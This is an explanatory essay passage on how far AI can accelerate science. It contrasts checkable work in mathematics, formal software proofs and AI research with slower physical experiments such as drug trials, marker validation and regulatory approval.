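A simulator can be accurate enough to narrow down which materials to test without being accurate enough to replace the tests. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidate materials have the property an engineer wants, and a simulator classifies 95% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. It will pass 95 good candidates and 4,995 bad ones. The engineer can skip about 95% of the laboratory tests and lose only five good materials. But fewer than 2% of the candidates that pass have the property, so the engineer should still test one in the laboratory before building a factory around it. titotal describes physicists screening candidates this way, starting with a quick, rough simulation and applying slower ones to the candidates that remain.

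Before engineers rely on a simulator's final answer, they need to validate the simulator in conditions like those in which they will use it. They should test rare and dangerous cases separately, because an average over easy cases can hide failures such as the missing cyclones. They should also compare the simulator with a simple rule, as the biologists did. If a search program chose the plan or design, they need to check that choice outside the simulator, since the simulator's errors may have made it look better than it is.

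Relying on a simulation is also safer when each run is short and starts from fresh measurements, or when someone can correct the plan as it unfolds. If neither is possible, the simulator has to be more accurate at every step. The required accuracy should rise with the harm a mistake could do, especially if the action can't be undone.

People can rely on an imperfect simulation as long as its results keep passing real-world tests. Weather forecasts pass such tests every day. Relying on a simulation of a year's treatment with a new drug is much harder to justify, because each prediction would take a year to check.

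## Problems that can be solved and checked inside a computer

A computer can check the answers to some very hard problems in seconds. Epoch AI, a research group, collects problems that nobody had solved when it chose them, but whose proposed solutions a program can test. One is to find a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill in a grid of this size, so no computer could try them all. But a program can check one grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications.

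Whether the grid is right depends only on the definition, so nobody needs to measure anything in the world. In the formula T = W/s + n × d, the number of real rounds, n, is zero, so faster thinking shortens the whole project.

### How a computer checks a proof

A counterexample can be just as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map scales area or volume near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial map.

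By July 2026, people using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is a map, and one way to check it is to calculate its Jacobian determinant, confirm that every variable cancels, and then find two points that the map sends to the same place. The map then has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, although brute force would be very unlikely to find it.

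Most theorems need a proof rather than a single example. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean, because the proof is broken into steps small enough for the computer to confirm that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If an AI proposes a step that doesn't follow, it gets an error message and can try again, often within seconds.

Lean can't check whether the author has stated the right theorem. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for counting numbers, which have no negatives, so a careless formula may not mean what its author intended. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which takes careful reading but no experiment.

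### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow that follows these equations can speed up without limit. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof for 88 hours, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents' combined working time was about 100 years. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and had the checked proof nine days later.

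On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of problems, according to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these families as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

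The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, or about 9%. That success rate is enough when checking is reliable, because the failures use up only computing time. If a checker wrongly passed 5% of the failed attempts, it would let through about 181 false results along with the 372 true ones, and about a third of the apparent discoveries would be wrong.

At first, 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs. Checking was less certain for proofs written only in ordinary prose. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking program, OSVerify, that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints.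 OpenAI's own reviewers had missed these mistakes, though the main conclusions survived. In another case, three AI reviews of a repaired proof found nothing wrong before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved later in October. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Anyone can check a proposed setting of the variables by going through the list, but there are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest lists. Computer scientists had relied on it in hundreds of papers to show that other problems are hard.

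OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm, also on 16 October, with no human input.

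This was a great theoretical result with no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time of 2 raised to some constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The hypothesis is false because the part after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. The paper estimates that algorithms of this design would not beat the best older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with some 1,800 digits. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expected "no immediate consequences for almost all people".

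The results of many papers that relied on the hypothesis may also still hold in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that similar results follow from an older assumption, that no method solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this assumption.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove it and failed, but improved a known result about the zeros (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that had taken him and Claude about six weeks.

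The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) reports that a computer needed hours to check it. Two groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they found that all 175,187 files passed, that the formal statement matched Riemann's, and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Alpöge did not yet understand every argument in it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people then shortened the code to 300,000 lines, and later to 76,000.

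djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* offers another comparison. It estimated from past cases that a notable conjecture has about an even chance of being proved within 100 years. At that rate, 100 open problems would produce one solution every year and a half or so. The estimate comes from a different list and has known biases, but it would take very large biases to explain the gap.

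Counterexamples can be easier to search for than proofs, but they made up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and his co-authors found a similar share, 21%, in the October release.

### Proofs about software

The same method solves problems of more obvious practical value. Programmers usually look for faults by running a program on many inputs. They can't try them all, but a proof can cover every input at once. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

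Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

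The proof doesn't cover longer inputs or faults other than memory errors. It also assumes that the chip works as specified. Nobody can prove that about a physical chip by reasoning alone, because a chip can overheat or have a manufacturing flaw.

### What this means for experimental science

If a theorem has a proof, the axioms already contain all the information needed to find it, so Kelly's objection that intelligence can't make up for missing data doesn't apply. The 2026 results are strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that people overlook much of what they could work out from the information they have. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, as saying that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis uses "a lot of things that people had toyed with".

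But the results don't show whether the existing data on ageing or lung disease contain the answers that patients need. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, shows what the equations imply. The equations treat water as a continuous substance, although it is made of molecules, so they would stop describing real water long before its speed became infinite. Proving more theorems about the equations can't show exactly where they stop being accurate.

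These systems also learned from a great deal of feedback. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* traces their progress over five years from primary-school sums, and points out that models can learn from their mistakes in math because answers are either right or wrong. AlphaZero similarly learned chess from the results of its games. Both are evidence that AI can improve very quickly when it gets fast, certain feedback.

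Defector's essay argues that the more a science depends on experiment, the harder it will be for AI to take over. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and still failed to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure is weak evidence, since Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis three months before it succeeded. The stronger reason to expect physics to be harder is that even a consistent theory of gravity could be false, and Lean cannot detect that.

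### AI research as computed experiment

AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in its need for experiments. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train a model with it and see how well the model does. The experiment happens inside a computer, but it can occupy thousands of chips for days or weeks.

One common measure of the result is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss on each piece of text is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece given the text before it. The loss is 1 bit if p is one half and 2 bits if p is a quarter. Researchers average this over a large amount of text.

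The feedback is less certain than a proof check. Two runs of the same method can give slightly different results, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The steps of a training run also have to happen in order, because each starts from the numbers the last one produced. A run of a million steps at one second each takes nearly 12 days. More chips can shorten each step, but only up to a point, because they have to exchange results before the next step begins. Still, a company has far more ways to shorten this wait than to shorten a year-long drug trial.

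AI is improving quickly at this kind of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reported that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Those tasks have checkable answers, so the figure may not apply to research whose answers are hard to judge, although METR also found progress on hard-to-score tasks.

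The models themselves are also improving faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, November 2026) calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. The trend alone can't show how much of the gain came from research by AI.

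In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude's share had originally taken 26% of the total time and Claude did it instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The limit will rise if Claude's share keeps growing.

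### The dispute over computing power

Even if AI eventually does all the thinking in AI research, it will still have to run experiments on a limited number of chips. The researchers Forethought interviewed in 2025 thought this would probably slow progress. Experiments already use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training of models it released.

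Economists use a formula to describe how far more of one resource can make up for a shortage of another:

R = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the speed of research, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of research work done by people or AIs. All three equal 1 today. The weight a is the importance of computing power, and ρ measures how easily extra research work can replace it. If ρ is negative and L grows without limit while C stays at 1, R can never exceed a^(1/ρ). The ceilings below are for a = 0.5.

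| ρ | Fastest possible research, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 or above | No ceiling |

When ρ is −1, this is exactly Amdahl's law. The dispute is so hard to settle because a small change in ρ can turn a modest speed-up into an enormous one, as the table shows. Studies of machines and workers in the wider economy usually find negative values of ρ, which suggests a fairly low limit on the speed-up.

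In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues against relying on those values because they come from fairly small changes in ordinary industries and may not hold if the number of researchers grows a thousandfold. Better researchers can also choose more informative experiments and learn more from small models. Some improvements, such as better ways of using a finished model, need no large training run. Davidson adds that as the largest models have grown, companies have been able to run fewer experiments at full size, yet their algorithms have kept improving.

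Better algorithms are another reason to doubt a fixed ceiling. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Software can therefore partly make up for a shortage of hardware. This helps less if researchers have to test each idea on the largest model their chips can train, because that model grows as algorithms improve.

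The choice between those two cases greatly affected the estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025), which used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of the model, research work and computing power could easily replace each other, so there was no ceiling. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two could hardly replace each other. There is too little data to show which version is right.

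In Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill concluded that more argument would not settle the debate. A company could, for example, give some research teams a tenth of their usual computing power for several months and compare their progress with other teams' progress. This would be a real-world experiment on research itself, and it might take most of a year to produce a result.

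The fall in pretraining loss during 2026 is some evidence that a shortage of chips hasn't yet stalled progress. But the leading companies were spending heavily on new data centres, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if AI did far more research on the same number of chips. If that research needed more chips, it would still face physical delays, because companies would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

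### Starting where feedback is cheap

These results make a two-stage argument more plausible than it was when Sotala suggested that an AI could begin with easy fields. An AI would first improve in mathematics, programming and AI research, and then use those improved abilities to solve physical problems with fewer tests.

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI (quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). There is now strong evidence for the first stage in mathematics and software, and somewhat less in AI research, where a shortage of chips might still slow it.

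The second stage requires more than being able to test something. An AI may also need to test it often. A large drug trial can give a clear answer, but researchers worldwide complete at most a few thousand such trials a year, while a computer can check far more proofs than that in a day. An AI can't learn medicine from trial results the way it learned to prove theorems, so its medical skill would have to carry over from other fields.

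Skill in mathematics and programming would probably help somewhat with problems that need experiments. A better mathematician can design experiments that distinguish between more hypotheses at once, and a better programmer can write faster simulators and laboratory control software. General models already apply what they learned in other areas. GPT-5, for instance, suggested several useful ingredients for making protein before it had seen the best earlier recipe. But neither mathematics nor programming can supply a missing measurement, such as how a new molecule affects an old person's liver.

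If an AI that had first improved itself needed only three of the twelve six-month rounds in the hypothetical ten-year project, it would save four and a half years of waiting. The project would still finish sooner if the self-improvement took less time than that. If the extra ability saved only one round, spending more than six months on self-improvement would delay the project, although it might still be worthwhile across many projects.

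The argument therefore depends on how many rounds of experiments a more capable model saves, which can't be measured from mathematical results. Researchers could measure it by giving successive models the same problem in the same autonomous laboratory and counting the rounds each one needs. If a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis needs almost as many rounds as GPT-5 did to reach the same protein production cost, its extra ability is doing little to replace experiments.

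## How far physical experiments can be sped up

Many scientists who use AI now have more ideas than they can test. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how AI is changing research. They took about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models and picked out the ones about scientific work. They also listed specialised models such as AlphaFold and surveyed scientists. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that the study covered 2,690 specialised models and 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Google, which sells Gemini, ran the study with Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

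On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time into more research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output.

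These are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Nearly a quarter of the scientists, and about a third of those in engineering and the physical sciences, said physical experiments or data collection held them back, so many scientists face some other limit. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble that it did not examine how good the untested hypotheses were. A growing list of poor ideas would be much weaker evidence that slow experiments hold science back. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) nevertheless calls checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

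A rougher poll of the drug industry suggests the same. The Pistoia Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes cooperation in life-science research, ran it at a London conference with sponsorship from the consultancy Thoughtworks. Of those who answered, 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reports benefit most from AI, while only 13% named the automation of workflows and experiments, and 1% named the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. The question seems to have been about who benefits most, so people who chose another answer may also see some value in the wet lab, although R&D World took the result to mean that only 1% do. Thoughtworks' *From pilots to platforms* adds that just 4% of the 170 respondents could identify a saving of more than 10% in cost or time, and 69% had no clear way to measure savings.

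AI companies' records help explain these answers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used OpenAI's ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. That kind of help reduces the time scientists spend thinking, but it doesn't shorten their experiments.

### What takes the time

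The length of a round, d, has two parts:

d = a + b

Here b is the time taken by the process being studied, such as cells growing or a disease progressing. Everything else goes into a, including design, ordering materials, queuing for a machine, handling samples and analysing the results. If AI and robots cut a to zero, the round would still take b, so the largest possible speed-up is d/b.

The table gives typical lengths for several kinds of experiment. The figures for clinical trials are the US Food and Drug Administration's general guide.

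| Experiment | Typical length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drug test on human cells | One to three days, once the cells are ready | Many cell lines divide about once a day |
| Drug test in mice with scarred lungs | Three to four weeks | The scars form over several weeks |
| Cancer safety study in rats | Two years | The rats take the drug for most of their lives |
| Phase I trial | Several months | 20 to 100 people try the drug, mainly for safety |
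| Phase II trial | Several months to two years | Up to several hundred patients show whether it seems to work |
| Phase III trial | One to four years | 300 to 3,000 patients show whether it really works and reveal rarer side effects |

For some of these experiments, most of the wait has little to do with biology. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that rentosertib's 71-patient Phase IIa trial ran from June 2023 to August 2024. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, but the trial lasted longer because 22 hospitals needed nine months to find and enrol everyone. The next table compares this trial with the GPT-5 protein project and the forecast for rentosertib's Phase III trial.

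| Round | Whole length (d) | Set by the subject (b) | Largest speed-up (d/b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of GPT-5's protein mixtures | About a month | 20 hours | 36 times |
| Rentosertib, Phase IIa | About 14 months | 12 weeks | 5 times |
| Rentosertib, Phase III to approval | Three to four years | 52 weeks | 3 to 4 times |

Nobody will reduce the time experiments take to zero. Ashu Singhal, co-founder of the laboratory software company Benchling, told R&D World that experiments fall roughly into thirds. One third is repetitive work that a company should automate itself, and another is work it should send to an outside laboratory. The rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating them. If each third took the same time and the first two became instant, the full set of experiments would be only three times faster.

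The last third may shrink, though, because much of the work of automating a one-off experiment is programming the machines, and systems such as AutoDNA already write that code. Handling animals is harder to automate. James Zou, who builds automated research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that today's laboratories can automate "mostly some chemistry experiments".

### Why some outcomes take years

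AI can read a mammogram in seconds, but it took years to learn how well this works in practice. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it.

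The researchers couldn't calculate those percentages on the day of the scans, because a missed cancer looks like a healthy result until the woman develops symptoms or has her next scan. So they had to follow the women for about two years. In an earlier report from the trial, they could say how many cancers were found in each group and that AI had cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, but not how many cancers were missed.

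Two years and 106,000 women were not enough to establish whether AI-supported screening reduces the number of cancers that appear between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but they affected fewer than two women in every thousand, so the difference could be due to chance. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size would need more than a million women. Researchers would have to wait even longer to find out whether AI-supported screening saves lives.

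Researchers could have done part of this faster with existing data. An AI can read mammograms from ten years ago, and hospital records show which of the women later had cancer. Such a test takes days and gives a good estimate of how well the AI reads scans. But it can't show how radiologists behave when they see the AI's advice, which is what the trial tested.

### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

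Insilico Medicine says it now takes 13 months on average to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years in the industry. Its drug rentosertib took 18 months to reach that point and about 30 months to reach tests in people.

The later stages have been much slower. The Phase IIa trial ended in August 2024, and the first patient in the Phase III trial took the drug in September 2026, 25 months later. The company presumably spent much of that time analyzing results, planning, raising money and dealing with regulators. If the lead investigator's forecast of three to four years is right, approval will come between late 2029 and late 2030. Designing the molecule instantly would have brought approval forward by at most a year and a half.

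The latest trial result is also less certain than the average gain of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity suggests. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% range of 10.9 to 185.9 for that gain. Patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres on average, with a 95% range from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at 119 millilitres, give or take 130, so chance could account for it. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. The Phase III trial therefore has to test both benefit and safety.

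Other AI-designed drugs are in a similar position. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited" (cited in Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026). AI has become good at finding candidates, but like many other drugs, these get stuck in Phase II, when companies have to show that a drug works in patients. Venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into the field this decade, and very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase II.

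IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI software to drug companies, wrote in October that the US Food and Drug Administration had not yet fully approved any AI-designed drug. That count depends on which drugs qualify as AI-designed. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026, and its designers used physics-based computer models from about 2016. But other researchers had already validated its target, so people disagree about whether AI discovered the drug.

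Because most drugs fail in trials, better reasoning could save time by choosing more promising drugs, even if no trial ran faster. By the Food and Drug Administration's general figures, about a third of drugs pass Phase II, so a company needs three attempts on average for each success. If each attempt takes 14 months and they run one after another, that takes 42 months. An AI that picked drugs with a two-thirds chance of passing would cut this to 21 months, the same saving as running every trial twice as fast. There is little sign of this yet, since AI-discovered drugs have generally failed in Phase II about as often as others, according to AJMC.

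### Running more at once

The simplest way to speed up slow experiments is to run more of them at the same time. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, each hospital enrolled about one patient every three months. At that rate, the 47 centres in the Phase III trial will need about 19 months to enrol 320 patients. Doubling the number of centres would save more than nine months, but adding centres cannot shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

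Britain's RECOVERY trial of treatments for COVID-19 shows how quickly a trial can enrol patients. It began in March 2020 and had enrolled more than 11,000 hospital patients by early June. Results announced that month showed that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The trial tested several treatments at once against the same comparison group and counted deaths within 28 days. A lung fibrosis trial could not enrol patients or measure deaths as quickly, because far fewer people have the disease and it kills over years.

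Enrolling more people can shorten a trial when researchers are counting events that could happen on any day, such as infections. A trial with 40,000 people will reach a given number of infections about ten times sooner than one with 4,000. This doesn't work for harm that builds up slowly. If a drug damages the liver only after two years, giving it to a million people for a month won't reveal the damage.

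A drug that works better also needs a smaller trial. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual rule of thumb is

patients per group = 16 × (s/D)²

where s is how much results vary from patient to patient and D is the difference the trial should detect. It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Judging by the rentosertib results, s is around 180 millilitres of lung capacity.

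| Real benefit (D) | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 60 millilitres | 144 |
| 120 millilitres | 36 |
| 240 millilitres | 9 |

A trial needs a quarter as many patients if the drug's benefit is twice as large. This arithmetic is behind Amodei's remark that trials take so long partly because most new drugs barely work. But it applies only to testing whether a drug works. A side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in a trial of 18 people, however effective the drug is.

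Some trials test a method instead of a single product. Primack and Rychlewski mention a Phase III trial by Moderna and Merck in which AI chooses targets in patients' tumours. One group gets treatments made for each patient's cancer plus an existing medicine, and the other gets the existing medicine plus a placebo. If regulators accept that the method works, the companies will not need a new trial for each new molecule, so one long trial could cover thousands of designs.

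### Early markers

Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. In rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, researchers tracked proteins in the blood, including COL1A1, which helps to make collagen, the main material in scars. COL1A1 levels fell most in patients on the highest dose, and patients whose levels fell further tended to gain more lung capacity. If these levels reliably predicted how the lungs change over a year, later trials might get an answer within weeks.

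A marker can also be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, so anyone relying on that marker would have approved the drugs. But when American researchers compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 63 deaths compared with 26 on the placebo.

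To trust a marker, researchers need trials that measured both the marker and the final outcome, and those trials take as long as the outcome takes to appear. Trials of many new drugs can then use the same marker, which saves time. An AI might find good markers in the records of old trials, where the outcomes are already known. These markers would work best for drugs similar to the old ones, because a new kind of drug may change the marker without helping the patient.

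A good marker would save the most time in studies of ageing. Insilico Medicine reports that six "ageing clocks", programs that estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body, gave lower ages after people took rentosertib. Nobody has shown that a lower reading after taking this drug means a longer life, and checking directly would take decades.

### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a large effort that finished early. It began in 1990 with a 15-year plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early but only 13% faster than planned. The project had also left about 8% of the genome unread, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle, and another team filled the gaps in 2022.

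The speedup during the project is better evidence for their argument. The laboratories finished reading their first billion letters of DNA in November 1999 and their second billion about four months later. New machines read many samples at once with much less human handling, and competition from a private company, Celera, gave the laboratories a reason to hurry. Today a laboratory can read a person's genome in about a day, thousands of times faster than the original project, though it has the earlier genome as a guide.

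DNA was unusually well suited to this kind of speed-up. Researchers can read it without waiting for anything to grow or fall ill, and different laboratories can read different pieces at the same time. In the formula d = a + b, almost all of the original 13 years was a. The project therefore shows that better instruments can greatly speed up measurement, but it offers little evidence about speeding up a 52-week treatment, where b is a large part of the wait.

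Faster DNA reading also moved the bottleneck to a later step. Biologists soon had long lists of genetic differences linked to disease, but needed slower experiments to learn what each one does. The scientists in the Google survey describe a similar problem with their growing backlogs.

### What needs permission

An AI company can buy more robots without asking anyone, but many of the largest speedups in medicine require regulators, hospitals or patients to agree.

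| Way to save time | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Faster handling and analysis of samples | Engineering and money |
| Preparing the next trial before the last one ends | Money that the company loses if the drug fails |
| An early marker in place of a slow outcome | Long trials to check the marker, then regulators' acceptance |
| Cells or simulations in place of animal tests | Proof that they predict harm as well, then regulators' acceptance |
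| More hospitals and faster enrolment | Contracts, ethics reviews and patients' consent |
| Infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine | Ethical approval and consent to a known risk |

RECOVERY shows how much faster approval can speed up a trial. Its organisers enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the plan, because British regulators and ethics committees treated it as urgent. The same steps often take months. The speedup didn't depend on new technology, so better AI isn't necessary to save time this way, and may not be enough.

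At the end of 2022, US legislators stopped requiring animal tests before a drug's first trial in people, though companies still need to give good evidence of safety. Other changes would be harder to justify for some diseases than for others. In 2021, British researchers deliberately infected 36 young volunteers with the COVID-19 virus, when the risk to healthy young people was low, but nobody could ethically give healthy people lung fibrosis to test rentosertib sooner.

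Patients also have to agree to join a trial, but refusal is not always the main obstacle. Joseph Unger and colleagues found in 2021 that 55% of cancer patients who were offered a place in a trial accepted. Many patients never get an offer, because their hospital isn't running a suitable trial or they don't meet the trial's entry conditions. AI could help by searching medical records for eligible patients, if privacy law and the patients allow it.

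Investors disagree about how much AI will help with this part of the work. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected it to help with statistics and documents, but not with "the big stuff" of setting up and enrolling trials at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners thought AI would eventually transform the industry, but said it would first need more biological data and rule changes from regulators.

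### Amodei's forecast for biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of being developed, roughly a tenfold speed-up. His forecast includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

We can test that number on rentosertib. Ren and colleagues write that developing a drug can take more than a decade. Suppose it takes ten years, or 520 weeks, and that everything could become instant except the treatment in Phases II and III, which for rentosertib lasts 12 and 52 weeks respectively. Development would then take 64 weeks, about eight times faster than now. So for a drug like this, a tenfold speed-up is slightly out of reach even under these unrealistically favourable assumptions, unless a marker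 or a more powerful drug shortens the trials. For an infection that runs its course in a week, the limit would be much higher.

Even if each trial took as long as it does now, medicine could advance faster by testing more drugs at once. If AI found ten times as many good drugs and companies tested them all at the same time, ten years could produce as many new treatments as a century does now. The United States approves about 50 new drugs a year, so this would mean about 500. It would also require roughly ten times as many successful trials, with the patients, doctors and hospitals to run them. Choosing better drugs to test would help by reducing the number of failed trials, which also need patients.

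Parallel work can't help where each discovery depends on the last. Suppose a century of progress against some disease would consist of ten generations of drugs, each designed using what was learned from patients' responses to the one before. To fit that into ten years, each generation could take only one year, and a single 52-week trial would use all of it. The forecast could still come true if a better thinker skipped most of the generations, as Yudkowsky would expect. Amodei himself argues that a few discoveries, mostly new tools, drive much of the progress, which would also shorten the sequence.

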